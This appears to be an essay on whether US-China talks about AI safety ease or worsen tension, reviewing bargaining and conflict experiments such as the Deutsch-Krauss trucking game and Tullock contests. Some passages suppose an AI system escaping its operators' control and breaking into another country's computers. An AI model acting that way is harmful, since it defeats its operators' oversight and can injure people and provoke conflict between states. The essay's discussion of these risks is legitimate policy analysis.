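# Whether dialogue between rival states on AI safety reduces or increases tension when conflict is high

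## What the question means and how an answer can be tested

Governments that distrust each other sometimes hold talks about the dangers of a technology they are both developing. The United States and the Soviet Union held them over nuclear weapons, and the United States and China have held them over artificial intelligence since 2024. Some experiments and studies of mediation suggest that talking helps less, or even does harm, when the conflict is severe, although most people assume that such talks calm a rivalry.

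Events in one week of November 2026 illustrate the puzzle. On the 16th the US Commerce Department filed a rule to curb Chinese companies' rental of advanced American AI chips in other countries' data centres, and the rule took effect on the 19th, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen the same day. Beijing's account of the meeting, as summarised in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, includes a call for closer coordination on AI safety but does not mention the chips.

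The case for dialogue is that each rival state assumes the other's intentions are worse than they are and prepares for the worst, and talking can show each side what the other intends. The case against is that bitter rivals come away from talks angrier and less willing to compromise.

*Communication and Conflict*, by the psychologists Krauss and Morsella, retells a Cold War episode that gives some support to both answers. In 1956 a translator rendered the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's remark to a Western diplomat as "We will bury you", and many Americans took it as a threat to annihilate them. According to the linguist Alan Melby, Khrushchev was only restating Marx's claim that communism would outlive capitalism, and "We will be present at your burial" would have been an equally accurate translation. Krauss and Morsella think a sentence of explanation would probably have made the remark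 less alarming, which is a point in favour of more talk. But Americans had heard the words correctly, and the remark did damage because Khrushchev made it at all, to an audience that already thought the worst of him.

Suspicion of this kind is easy to produce. Krauss and Morsella cite work from 1946 in which the psychologist Solomon Asch showed people a sentence by Thomas Jefferson in praise of "a little rebellion, now and then". People who believed that Lenin had written it understood it quite differently from those who believed that Jefferson had. Listeners likewise interpret a rival's reassurance in the light of who is speaking.

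Krauss and Morsella conclude that communication is a "neutral instrument" that can convey threats as well as offers. They say that when the parties have no real wish to settle, communication is as likely to intensify the disagreement as to moderate it. This is a judgement in a handbook chapter, not a measured rate. In the experiment they rely on most, which Krauss ran with Morton Deutsch in 1966, being able to talk did little to help bargainers who could obstruct each other, and sometimes left them worse off.

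### Frontier AI, and why rivals would discuss its safety

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. "General-purpose" separates them from, say, a chess program: one and the same system can write software, summarise a stack of reports and look for weaknesses in a computer network. The label moves as the technology does, so a system that belongs to the frontier one year may not belong to it the next. Companies train and run these systems on large numbers of advanced chips, which is why a rule about renting chips is a serious matter between two states that both want to lead. (The Trump administration's official name for artificial intelligence is "super intelligence", or SI, and the term turns up in American statements about the talks.)

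Two governments can compete to have the better AI system and still both want to avoid some outcomes, such as accidental war. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, warns in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone has defined which decisions humans must make. The danger is plausible, but he concedes that there are still few concrete scenarios of how an AI error would start or widen a war.

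Loss of control is another. Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of the technology company Meta, wrote that month that he found it hard to imagine people staying in control of systems a thousand times more capable than themselves. If he is right, it matters little which country's laboratory builds such a system first. Even a much less capable program could escape its operators in one country and break into computers in another, and to the victims this could look exactly like an attack by the first country's government. A quick message between the governments might prevent a reprisal.

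Governments still have reasons to keep quiet. A government that explains what went wrong with its most advanced system also tells its rival something about how advanced the system is.

### What counts as dialogue

Dialogue is any exchange of messages between representatives of rival parties, whether or not they are trying to reach an agreement. It takes very different forms. In an exchange of views, officials describe how they see a danger without having to give anything up. In bargaining, they trade concessions. Both are usually direct, with no third party between the rivals. Mediation adds a third party who helps but has no power to impose a settlement. A crisis line, often called a hotline, is a standing channel for urgent messages between governments, and it can be worth having even if it goes unused for years.

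Evidence about one of these forms is weak evidence about another. If a mediator fails to reconcile two divorcing parents, we learn very little about whether a telephone link can stop a naval collision from becoming a war. The forms also carry different risks. Krauss and Morsella compare messages passed through third parties to the children's game in which a sentence changes a little with each retelling. They add that people who dislike each other tend to fill the gaps in a garbled message with something worse than the original. Direct talk avoids the retelling but puts two people who may detest each other in the same room.

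### Three scales of intensity

Conflict intensity is how severe a conflict is, and "severe" can mean at least three things.

One is hostility, or how much the parties dislike and distrust each other. Two neighbours who have not spoken politely since an argument about a hedge are very hostile, though the hedge is worth almost nothing and neither could do the other much harm.

Opposed interests are a separate matter, because they can exist despite goodwill. Two friends who apply for the same job may sincerely wish each other well, but only one of them can get it.

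The third scale is the harm each side can do to the other. This can be high even when the two sides get on well and want the same things. Business partners on good terms, for example, may each hold the password to the firm's joint account, so either could quickly ruin the other if they fell out.

These scales can move separately, and people who study conflict often vary one and then draw conclusions about another. The bargaining problem in the 1966 experiment was fairly easy to solve, but the players' ability to block each other turned it into a contest. That was a change in capacity to harm, not in hostility, so it doesn't show that talk fails between people who hate each other.

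The three are not all at the same level for the United States and China, either. At Shenzhen the presidents hugged, Xi praised Trump's efforts and Trump called Xi his friend. Two days before they met, the Chinese commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures over the chip rule. The two men showed little hostility, but their governments' interests in advanced chips remained directly opposed.

### What "reducing tension" can mean

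Tension is the expectation of hostile acts. Observers can see it in threats, countermeasures, military alerts and statements of distrust. It differs from intensity because two states may want incompatible things for decades without either expecting the other to attack soon. Hardening is a move by either side to a more extreme or less flexible position after talking, whether or not the talking caused it.

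When somebody claims that talks reduced tension, the claim could refer to any of four results:

- The parties settled the dispute. They signed something, or one of them dropped its demand.
- They became less hostile, in the sense that they distrust each other less and describe each other in milder terms, even if the dispute goes on.
- Accidental clashes became rarer, because each side can now check whether an alarming event was deliberate.
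- The parties showed restraint in the competition itself. One or both built less, deployed later or held back a measure aimed at the other.

The same talks can make an accidental clash less likely and speed up the AI race. Suppose officials from two rival states meet to agree how they will warn each other when an AI system escapes its operators' control. To make the procedure workable, one delegation describes what its best system did the last time this happened. The other delegation now knows whom to call and will be slower to mistake a runaway program for an attack. But it has also learned that its country is further behind than it thought, and it goes home and asks for twice the research budget.

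That case is invented, but officials do distinguish between the results in practice. After Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks contains this understanding. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports an interview in which he said that the understanding had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. If both armed forces act on the understanding, it could count as progress on accidental clashes, but it does not restrain the competition.

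### How talk helps and how it does harm

The simplest use of talk is coordination. When both sides want the same outcome and only have to agree on how to reach it, such as which office takes an urgent call at night, a short conversation is enough. Talk can also correct a false belief about what the other side wants or is about to do. It lets each side make promises, though these are only as credible as the reasons for believing them. It also makes officials familiar with each other, so they know whom to call and have some idea how the other person sounds when he is bluffing. Krauss and Morsella see some hope in this familiarity, because rivals who work together just to understand each other's words are already cooperating a little and may build on it.

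Dialogue can do harm by carrying threats as well as offers. It can also expose disagreement. Some quarrels are misunderstandings, but Krauss and Morsella stress that understanding someone does not imply agreeing with him. Two parties with irreconcilable goals who fully understand each other can no longer believe that their quarrel is a misunderstanding. A mild example came at the Shenzhen meeting, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation and Xi called for AI to remain under human control. Euronews used the contrast as its headline in *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

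Promises become harmful when one side breaks them or seems to, because a new restriction then looks like a betrayal as well as another unfriendly act. When China's commerce ministry objected to the chip rule, its spokesperson said that such practices departed from the "important consensus" the two heads of state had reached, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The vaguer the agreement, the easier it is for each side to believe sincerely that the other has violated it.

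Delay is harder to spot because from outside it looks like patience. A government may continue its own programme while prolonging a negotiation so that its rival puts off a sanction or a weapons decision.

Negotiators speak to their audiences at home as well as to each other. Krauss and Morsella describe a mayor who negotiates pay with the teachers' union and feels obliged to show every other union in the city that he would risk a strike, and a union leader who must keep an ordinary concession from looking weak to his own members. Presidents have the same difficulty with larger audiences. Leaders may also have a motive not to settle, since few things unite a group as well as a common enemy. Krauss and Morsella advise negotiators to reduce the number of audiences, which favours private talks, but privacy makes it harder for outsiders to learn what anyone promised.

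### How to tell whether talk made the difference

The order of events is weak evidence of whether dialogue reduces tension, because it does not show what would have happened if Trump and Xi had not met. In that November week, the American rule came first, then the Chinese threat, then the friendly meeting. The meeting may have calmed a growing quarrel, or it may have stopped nothing, since the rule took effect the same day.

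In a laboratory, an experimenter can randomly assign some pairs to talk and others not to, so any consistent difference between the two groups comes from the talking. The experiment is less realistic, though, because volunteers who play for small sums over an hour or so are very different from governments with armies. Governments don't choose at random whether to talk. They may open talks because relations are already improving, in which case talking will look more useful than it is. Or they may open them because the situation has become frightening, in which case talks will tend to coincide with disasters they did not cause.

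For real negotiations, an investigator has to work from smaller clues: whether the change came in the matter the two sides discussed, whether officials had already planned it before the talks, and whether the people who made the decision mentioned the talks when they explained it to colleagues, not just to the press. It also helps to decide beforehand which of the four results would count as success, because after almost any summit enthusiasts and critics can each find a result that supports their view.

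Claims that talks hardened a government's position need the same checks. A leader may give a harsh speech after a meeting to impress voters while still being willing to accept the same terms as before. Showing that the talks hardened the government's position requires knowing what it would have accepted beforehand, and governments rarely publish that.

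## The trucking game: when bargainers who could threaten were allowed to talk

The 1966 experiment that Krauss and Morsella rely on grew out of a game about two trucking firms. Morton Deutsch and the same Robert Krauss, psychologists at Bell Telephone Laboratories in New Jersey, designed the game to study how people bargain when they can threaten each other, and published it in 1960. In later versions they let the players talk. The game is relevant to rival governments because the players could easily hurt each other, both stood to gain from an agreement, and some of them could communicate.

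Two players sit in separate cubicles, where each can see her own controls and the experimenter but not her opponent. One runs a firm called Acme and the other a firm called Bolt, and each drives a single truck to a destination on the far side of the map. The quick route is a main road that both firms share, but it is too narrow for two trucks to pass. If they meet, one eventually has to reverse. Each firm can avoid this by taking a long, winding road instead.

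*Resource Dilemma Games* (Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, 2016) describes the payoffs in the first experiment, in which pairs of women played. Each player started with $4 and earned 60 cents for every completed trip, minus 1 cent for every second it took. A trip by the long road always lost her 10 cents.

In some versions, one or both players also control a gate at their own end of the narrow road. A player can shut her gate as her truck passes through it, which blocks the other truck.

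### One trip in cents

A player who takes the long road spends 70 cents to earn 60. Each second costs one cent, so the trip lasts 70 seconds. The long road is 50% longer than the main road, according to psychologist Jeremy Dean's account of the experiments, PsyBlog's *Negotiation In Psychology* (2023). If the trucks move at a steady speed, an unobstructed trip on the main road therefore takes about 47 seconds and makes a profit of about 13 cents. The delays in this table are invented, but the payments follow the game's rules.

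| What happens on the trip | Acme | Bolt | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt waits 10 seconds and lets Acme through | +13 | +3 | +16 |
| Both take the long road | −10 | −10 | −20 |
| Acme shuts its gate, which costs Acme 10 seconds and Bolt 30 | +3 | −17 | −14 |
| The trucks meet and stand still for 30 seconds, then Bolt backs up and loses 20 more | −17 | −37 | −54 |

Taking turns is easily the best policy. Over 20 trips, two players who alternate giving way each make a profit of $1.60. If they both play safe and take the long road every time, each loses $2, half of what she started with.

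The players only have to settle who waits, and on these figures waiting costs 10 cents. A standoff costs each of them far more. Even when Acme uses the gate successfully, it makes only 3 cents, compared with the 13 it would have made if Bolt had held back.

### What the gates did

Players without gates soon learned to share the road, and on average each made a profit. When only Acme had a gate, both players lost money, though Acme lost less than Bolt. Pairs with two gates lost the most. They got into standoffs almost at once, and each player kept losing a cent a second while neither truck moved.

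Bolt lost less when only Acme had a gate than when both players had one. This is surprising because common sense suggests that a player facing an armed opponent is better off armed too, if only as a deterrent. In this game, Bolt's gate let her retaliate but didn't protect her.

Deutsch and Krauss had expected this kind of trouble. Their design rested on two assumptions, which Ramsey (1974) sets out in *Social Psychological Threat Research*, a review prepared for the US Office of Naval Research. The first is that people whose interests conflict will use a threat if they have one, and will be readier to use it the more intense the conflict is. The second is that whoever receives the threat will see the other side as hostile, and will threaten back or resist harder.

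PsyBlog illustrates the second assumption with a neighbour who asks someone to water her plants while she is on holiday. Most people would agree and feel good about it. But if she adds that she will otherwise leave her television on at full volume, agreeing means giving in to a threat. Similarly, a player in the trucking game who reverses out of the narrow road to let the other truck by is being considerate, unless she is giving in to a closed gate.

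### Letting the players talk

The players in the first experiment could not speak to each other, so its result may be less damning than it looks. Players who can talk should quickly agree to take turns. *Studies of interpersonal bargaining* (Deutsch and Krauss, 1962) tested this by giving players headphones and letting them say what they liked, with no gates, one gate or two, as before.

It made no significant difference to what the players earned. Pairs who said more did not earn more, either.

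The players in this experiment hardly used the line. They talked considerably less than people normally do, and said afterwards that they had found it difficult to start a conversation with someone who was effectively a stranger. So the result could mean that talk is useless between people who can block each other, or only that these players were too shy to talk much. Pairs that talked more did not earn more, which is weak evidence against the second explanation, since they should have done better if talk helped. It is weak because pairs chose how much to say, and a pair in trouble may have had more reason to talk than a pair that was getting along well, which would hide a real benefit. The same selection effect arises when governments open talks because a situation has become frightening.

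In a third experiment, Deutsch and Krauss required the players to say something on each of the 20 trips, on any subject they chose. The experimenter gently reminded those who forgot.

*The Face of Bargaining* (Deutsch, 1961) reports that talk helped this time, but only in pairs with one gate. According to PsyBlog, those pairs then earned nearly as much as pairs with no gates. Pairs with no gates were already doing well and had little left to gain. Being made to talk did very little for pairs with two gates, although they had the most to gain from an agreement.

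Deutsch's explanation has two parts. The first is that players have motives both to cooperate and to compete. Talk can tip the balance when these are fairly even, as they may have been with one gate, but two gates seem to have pushed the players too far towards competition for talk to help. The second is the need to keep face. A player with no gate loses no face by waiting her turn, because everyone can see that she can't force the other player to give way. When both have gates, the one who waits has backed down to an equal. Ramsey cites a 1968 experiment by Brown that supports this second part. Bargainers were more likely to retaliate against a threat if they had lost face before an audience that mattered to them, and presidents always have such an audience.

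Forced communication encouraged outcomes that benefited both sides in only one of the three conditions, so PsyBlog's conclusion that it encourages them in general is too generous. Two governments that can each do the other serious damage look more like the pairs with two gates.

### What the players said, and when

What the players said to each other may explain much of the failure. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong, citing a 1983 work by McClintock, Stech and Keil, describes the messages in trucking games as mostly threats, which did nothing to reduce the conflict. An opponent can clearly understand a threat to shut the gate again without the conflict easing.

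The same textbook contrasts this with experiments by Leigh Thompson, published in 1991, on negotiations in which the two sides wanted different things and could both do well. Negotiators tended to start out convinced that any gain for the other side was a loss for them. Talking could correct this false belief. Those who exchanged information understood the other side's priorities more accurately and reached better agreements, even when only one of the two asked questions. It is hard to find a similar false belief in the trucking game, where anyone can see after a trip or two that standing nose to nose loses money.

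In their 1966 experiment, Krauss and Deutsch taught some players how to make fair proposals before the game. They also varied whether pairs could talk before reaching a deadlock or only afterwards. According to Ramsey's brief summary, players with the coaching bargained more successfully than those without it, and talk after a deadlock worked better than talk before one.

This result is more hopeful than readers of Krauss and Morsella would expect. They cite the same study as a warning against naive faith in communication, and they don't mention the coaching. The two accounts are compatible if an open line did little on its own but players who knew how to make a fair offer used it better. Krauss and Morsella say something similar elsewhere in the chapter. They call the quality of the proposals the most critical thing in any negotiation, and say it would be foolish to expect people to accept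 a bad deal because it was well communicated. Their description of communication as a neutral instrument makes most sense if read this way. Players could use a headset to propose taking turns as easily as to make a threat, and the coaching made that proposal more likely.

It is less clear how much of this would hold outside the laboratory. In the trucking game, taking turns going first is an obvious fair proposal, and the coach only has to get the players to make it. Two governments in dispute over advanced chips have no such obvious proposal, and they may disagree about what would be fair.

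We can only guess why talking should work better after a deadlock. Perhaps players who talk beforehand use the time to stake out claims, each hoping the other will give way. After a deadlock, they have just experienced the losses that come from refusing to yield. If governments behave the same way, talks will be most productive after a bad scare, which is awkward for AI safety talks because they are largely meant to prevent one.

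### Objections to the game

Players earned only a few cents a trip, and these low stakes may have exaggerated the effect of the gates, since beating the other player may well have been worth more to people than 13 cents. Low stakes can't explain the differences between the conditions, though, because players without gates had the same weak incentive and managed to share the road. It isn't obvious how bigger stakes would change the result. Someone playing for a month's wages might have left her gate open, but she might also have fought harder to go first.

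The instructions raise a similar doubt. The experimenter stressed that each player should make as much money as she could for herself and that the other's profit was no concern of hers. This gave the players no reason to regard the road as a joint problem, although even a purely selfish player would do best by taking turns. The players were also in a hurry, because every second cost them money, including the time they spent talking. Diplomats usually have more time, though not always in a military crisis.

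A more serious objection is that shutting a gate is more than a threat. Deutsch and Krauss defined a threat as communicating an intention to do something that would damage the other's interests, but a player who shuts a gate warns her opponent and punishes her in the same move. The game gives her no way to issue a warning and then decide not to carry it out. The original results are therefore better evidence about the power to obstruct than about threats as such. Later work partly separated the two. Gumpert's 1967 experiment, which Ramsey also reviews, combined the ability to threaten with varying power to punish. Bargainers who had both made more threats, became more competitive and tended to get worse deals.

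Deutsch softened his conclusion in 1973, when he argued that threats need not make bargaining worse because the recipient may accept a threat as legitimate, especially from somebody of higher status or in greater need. Harold Kelley had made a similar point about legitimacy in 1965. The players in the original game had no reason to think either had a better claim to the road, so a closed gate looked like bullying. This matters for states, which nearly always believe their own restrictions are legitimate but seldom convince the other side.

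The players at Bell were women in clerical and supervisory jobs, so the common complaint that laboratory psychology studies only students does not apply. For a later doctoral thesis at the University of Stirling, Mack (1969) had 192 undergraduates play a version of the game for 30 trips, in 48 pairs of men and 48 pairs of women. Men and women played no differently, and it did not matter whether players had full information about each other's payoffs. The second result is a little surprising, since one might expect people to bargain better when they can see what the other side stands to lose. Mack also found that a handful of personality traits went with behaviour in the game, but he had tested 53 traits against several measures, so a few would look important by chance. He recommended only further study. Because he compared groups with different information, rather than groups with and without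 gates, his results neither confirm nor undermine what Deutsch and Krauss found about gates. They do make it less likely that the game works only with women from a telephone company. None of the players in either study negotiated for a living, and professionals might have handled two gates better.

Repeat experiments also suggest that the damage fades. In many cases, players learned to cope with the gates and earned more as the game went on (the textbook cites Shomer, Davis and Kelley, 1966, and Lawler, Ford and Blegen, 1988). An average over 20 trips combines the early fights with whatever the pair had worked out by the end. This is encouraging for rivals who meet repeatedly over small matters, such as fishing boats or customs checks, but less so where the first few clashes could be disastrous.

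### Means to harm rather than hatred

In all of these experiments, the gates changed only the players' capacity to harm each other. The players were strangers from the same workplace with no grievances against each other, and they disagreed over a few cents. The conflict was therefore about as mild as possible on the other two scales of intensity, which are hostility and opposed interests.

Any hostility came afterwards. This fits the theory Deutsch worked on for much of his career. AC4's *Ten Major Scientific Contributions*, a summary of his work from a Columbia University research centre, describes how competitive tasks lead to poor communication, suspicion and threats, while cooperative ones lead people to be open and to notice what they have in common. On this view, bad communication is often a result of the situation, which would explain why adding a better channel to the two-gate game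 did so little to improve it.

In a related 1965 experiment, Hornstein varied how large the players' threats were and how equally they were divided. Smaller threats led to more profitable bargains, and so did more unequal ones, which fits the finding that one gate did less damage than two. But players threatened each other less often the more equal they were, even when both could inflict heavy punishment. Equals seem to have been more careful about making threats, yet they still got less out of the bargaining. If so, a quiet period between two well-armed rivals is weak evidence that they are close to a settlement.

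The trucking game did not use players who hated each other. Later experiments on promises and contests came closer to that condition, and mediators who keep quarrelling parties in separate rooms regularly deal with real hatred.

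## Later experiments: promises, contests and seeing the rival's point of view

The trucking game's results on talking are unusually discouraging, because people do better in most laboratory games when they can speak to each other. The clearest evidence comes from social dilemmas, in which each person gains by acting selfishly, whatever the others do, but everyone would be better off if they all cooperated.

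Bochet, Page and Putterman (2002), in *Communication and Punishment in Voluntary Contribution Experiments*, used a standard version of the voluntary contribution game with undergraduates at Brown University. In each of ten rounds, the four members of a group each received 10 experimental dollars and divided them between a private account and a group account. Every dollar in the group account paid 40 cents to each member, so a player who contributed a dollar lost 60 cents, but the group as a whole gained 60 cents. If everyone kept the money, each earned 10 dollars, and if everyone contributed all of it, each earned 16. If one player kept hers while the other three contributed everything, she earned 22 and each of the others earned 12.

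Talking makes a large difference in practice, although standard theory predicts none because nothing a player says changes these payoffs or binds her to anything. Sally (1995) reviewed 37 experiments and, according to Bochet and colleagues, found that people who had talked face to face often contributed everything they had. In *Promises and Punishment*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) say they expect communication to increase cooperation, and cite a meta-analysis by Balliet (2010), which pools the results of many experiments, in support.

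The form of communication also matters. Bochet and colleagues let some groups talk face to face for five minutes before the first round, gave others a typed chat room, and let others exchange only numbers, as proposed contributions. Talking face to face was very effective and chat raised contributions substantially, but exchanging numbers had almost no net effect. Words apparently mattered more to players than seeing each other. Brosig and colleagues, however, concluded from their own experiments that tone of voice, facial expression and body language account for much of the benefit.

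These results look very different from those of the trucking game, where most messages were threats. One reason may be that Bochet and colleagues banned threats in the face-to-face meetings and stayed within earshot to enforce the ban. Rival governments have no outside party to enforce such a rule when they talk.

The power to hurt each other did not cancel the benefit of talk, though. In half of the conditions, players could pay 25 cents to take a dollar from another member of the group after seeing what everyone had contributed. Groups with both chat and this option contributed more than groups with chat alone, although they didn't earn significantly more. This seems to contradict the finding that talk did little for pairs with two gates. The likely difference is that a player who shut her gate could get through first, whereas a player who fined someone in Bochet's game gained nothing from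 it directly. Weapons that give an advantage to whoever uses them first are probably worse for dialogue than weapons that are good only for retaliation. (People did not always use the fines sensibly. About 20% of the money went on punishing players who had contributed more than their group's average.)

### A contest in which the spending is lost

No one has to lose in a social dilemma, but rivals in a race usually believe that someone will. Economists often study this kind of rivalry with a Tullock contest, named after Gordon Tullock. Both sides spend resources to win a prize, and each side's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. Neither side gets back what it spent.

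Suppose Anna and Ben each start a round with 1,000 points and compete for a prize of another 1,000. If Anna spends 300 and Ben spends 100, she has a 75% chance of winning. If both spend 250, each has an even chance and finishes with 1,250 points on average. If neither spends anything, their chances are still even, but each finishes with 1,500 on average. But if Ben spends nothing, Anna can guarantee herself the prize by spending a single point, which leaves her with 1,999.

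If two players care only about their own points, each spends 250 in equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing only her own spending. Players who also care about their relative position may spend more. If α is how much a player minds being behind and β is how much she minds being ahead, equilibrium spending becomes 500 × (1 + α − β) / (2 + α − β). A player who doesn't mind being ahead (β = 0) but minds each point she is behind as much as losing a point of her own (α = 1) spends about 333. Governments that worry about falling behind are presumably more like this player than like one who cares only about her own points.

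Experiments generally find that talking reduces spending in such contests. Eisenkopf (2015), in *Communication and Conflict Management*, tested whether this holds when the parties have already been fighting. At the University of Konstanz, 273 students played 50 rounds of a contest with the rules above, in fixed pairs. Nobody could talk in the first ten rounds. In rounds 11 to 25, some pairs could chat on screen for a minute before each decision. The chat then closed for the last 25 rounds.

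In one setting, the winner of each round received 1,000 points. In the other, after all 50 rounds, a computer picked one and gave its winner 50,000 points. The average prize per round was the same, but players could share only the small prizes fairly. The table shows average spending per player.

| | Rounds 1–10 | Rounds 11–25 | Rounds 26–50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many prizes, chat in rounds 11–25 | 260 | 32 | 29 |
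| Many prizes, no chat | 275 | 227 | 198 |
| One prize, chat in rounds 11–25 | 240 | 51 | 63 |
| One prize, no chat | 226 | 223 | 239 |

This is strong evidence in favour of talk. Most groups agreed in their first minute of chat to spend almost nothing, and few players criticised or insulted each other. Many kept to the agreement for the remaining 25 rounds, even though they could no longer remind each other of it and could gain almost 500 points in a round by cheating. Some pairs took turns winning by spending one point, much as the sensible truck drivers took turns on the road.

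Other groups could chat with a third player, whose income fell whenever the contestants spent more. The third player's presence made no significant difference, even when that player could take points away from the contestants. Only about a tenth of the third players with this power threatened to use it.

The single prize made peace harder to keep. Among the pairs who could chat, with or without a third player, about 98% in the many-prize setting had settled by rounds 21 to 25, compared with 74% in the one-prize setting. By the last five rounds, these shares had fallen to 70% and 42%. Eisenkopf counted a pair as settled if its average spending was no more than one point. The averages in the table are well above one because a few pairs that failed to settle spent heavily.

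Whether frontier AI offers one prize or many depends partly on what the rival governments believe. Their situation is closer to the many-prize setting if they expect to go on sharing markets and discoveries, and closer to the contest for a single prize of 50,000 points if they think whoever builds the most capable system first will have a permanent lead.

Heavy spending before the talks had some lasting effect. For every extra 100 points in Eisenkopf's measure of a pair's early spending, players spent about 16 points more while they could chat and about 15 more after the chat closed. These increases are small compared with the fall in spending from about 260 points to about 30, so talking helped slightly less in the fiercer contests but still reduced spending.

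Even this modest effect may not come from the fighting, because Eisenkopf did not assign some pairs to fight hard at the start and others to go easy. Pairs that included a very competitive person probably spent more in the early rounds and would have spent more later anyway. He also points out that the players were strangers with no real grievance against each other, and suggests that researchers looking for the limits of communication might recruit people from hostile groups. The contest is a much better test of opposed interests than the trucking game was, but we learn little more from it about hatred.

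### Promises, and what happens when people break them

Dufwenberg and colleagues designed their experiment around the possibility that a broken promise makes people angrier than no promise at all.

In one version of their game, an investor and a partner have $5 each. The investor can keep her money, which ends the game, or invest it, which doubles the total to $20. Her partner can then share, which gives her $13 and leaves him $7, or take, which gives her $3 and leaves him $17. If he takes, she can accept the $3 or reject it, and if she rejects it, both get nothing from that round.

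An investor who cared only about money would always accept the $3. The experiment tests a theory in which she may reject it out of frustration, defined as the gap between what she expected at the start and the best she can still get. If her partner takes, her frustration is $10 if she confidently expected $13, and $2 if she expected only to keep her original $5. The theory multiplies this frustration by the partner's $17 and by her sensitivity to anger, and she rejects the offer if the result is greater than the $3 she would give up. An investor who expected $13 would therefore reject the offer at a fifth of the sensitivity needed by one who expected $5. If her partner foresees this, he has a selfish reason to keep his word.

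Two hundred people at Virginia Tech played ten versions of the game with different sums, paired at random and anonymously in each round. Everyone played ten rounds in which the partner could first send the investor a short message and ten without messages. The investor invested and the partner shared fairly in 60% of games with messages, compared with 47% without. The players' combined earnings were $16.41 a game with messages and $15.43 without.

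Most of the rise in cooperation seems to have come from promises. About a third of the messages promised to share if the investor invested. These raised the investor's expectations, while other messages on average did not change them. When investors trusted partners who had made a promise, the partners kept it 95% of the time. Some of these partners had probably intended to share anyway, so the promise itself doesn't explain all of their sharing. The overall rise in cooperation is harder to attribute to existing intentions, because the experimenters decided when people could send messages.

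Investors were more likely to reject an offer after a broken promise than after a message without a promise, as the theory predicts. But partners broke only 15 promises in the whole experiment, which is very little evidence. The evidence that frustration was the cause is mixed. Investors who expected their partners to share were more likely to reject a bad offer, but this could reflect other differences between them and investors who expected less. When the researchers allowed for differences between individuals, expectations were still linked to investors' stated plans to reject, but the link with actual rejections was no longer significant.

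Any anger over broken promises did not outweigh the gain from talking. When messages were possible, investors received fewer bad offers but rejected a slightly larger share of them. The difference in rejection rates was not significant. Overall, 82 of 1,000 games with messages ended with both players getting nothing, compared with 97 of 1,000 without.

The experiment also varied how far the players' interests conflicted, and a bigger temptation to take made sharing rarer. When the partner could gain only a little by taking and the investor could punish him at little cost, he nearly always shared. At the other extreme, where taking earned him another $10 and rejecting cost the investor $5, he shared only about 20% of the time. Yet in all ten versions, including those with the sharpest conflict, partners who had made a promise were more likely to share than those who had sent some other message.

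A poor start did not prevent fair outcomes later, either. In sessions that began without messages, 35% of the first ten games ended in a fair share. Once messages became possible, the figure rose to 61%, about the same as in sessions that had begun with messages. However, governments negotiate with the same rival for decades, whereas these players never knew who their partner was and so never had to decide whether to trust someone they knew had cheated them before.

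Rival states also argue about what was promised. In the laboratory, a partner wrote that he would share and then either did or didn't. The "important consensus" that China invoked against the American chip rule was far less definite. If unmet expectations are what make people angry, a vague promise could be worse than none, since it can raise hopes that the other side never meant to fulfill.

### When seeing the rival's view makes people more hawkish

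Much of the case for dialogue assumes that rivals who understand each other will be less afraid. Dialogue is meant to solve what political scientists call a security dilemma, in which each side takes steps to defend itself, fails to see how threatening those steps look to the other, and interprets the other's response as aggression. The obvious remedy is to get people to see the situation from the rival's point of view, which psychologists call perspective-taking.

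Kertzer, Brutger and Quek tested perspective-taking as a remedy in *Perspective Taking and the Security Dilemma* (2024), using a survey experiment on members of the public in China and the United States. They found signs of security-dilemma thinking in both countries, especially among the Chinese respondents. Perspective-taking changed the policies people supported, but often towards escalation rather than cooperation. They conclude that scholars of international relations have overstated how much empathy helps.

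The result is understandable because how someone imagines a rival's point of view depends on what she already believes about the rival. An American who imagines how a naval patrol looks from Beijing may decide that the Chinese are frightened and that the ships should keep their distance. But if she already thinks China is dangerous, she may decide that the Chinese are angry and about to respond, which would confirm her belief and make her want more ships.

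This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that a remedy for conflict can backfire. But the respondents only imagined the rival's position, so the study didn't test dialogue itself. They had only their own assumptions to work with, and an actual conversation might correct those where they are mistaken. The study challenges one way dialogue is supposed to reduce tension, but leaves open whether dialogue could do so by other means, such as a reliable promise or a better procedure for emergencies.

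Other work on perspective-taking is divided. *Patriotism or Pressure* (2025), an unreviewed preprint on the South China Sea dispute, draws on surveys and experiments in the same two countries and finds that perspective-taking reduced support for escalation. It also finds that nationalists were consistently more hawkish, especially when they attributed hostile motives to the other side. *Perspective Taking through Partisan Eyes* argues that empathy with other countries increases support for international agreements, because people take more considerations into account, but that attachment to a political party weakens the effect. These findings could all be true if perspective-taking helps people who have not made up their minds about the rival but does little for those who have, or makes them more hostile. If so, it will be least useful where hostility is greatest, though the preprint is too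 preliminary to establish how often it backfires.

In a monograph on American competition with China, Abbe (2026) also warns that perspective-taking can amplify conflict, but she considers it necessary and wants the United States to train people to do it better. She is concerned that American observers tend to project their own way of thinking onto the Chinese, while Chinese observers tend to see the relationship as adversarial. Two delegations with these habits could each leave a meeting wrongly believing that they now understood the other.

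Leaders' statements after a meeting can also undo some of its benefits. The University of Hong Kong's *Faculty members* page describes an experiment, carried out during a trade war between the United States and China, on ways of presenting a retreat as a victory. The researchers found that such claims could reduce the Chinese public's disapproval of their government for de-escalating. But when the United States made the same claims, it could undermine Beijing's effort, even if the United States was the one backing down. If two presidents both claim victory, each may therefore make it harder for the other to keep the peace they agreed.

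### Students, the public and governments

The usual objection to these experiments is that officials are more expert and less emotional than the students or survey respondents who took part, and would behave differently.

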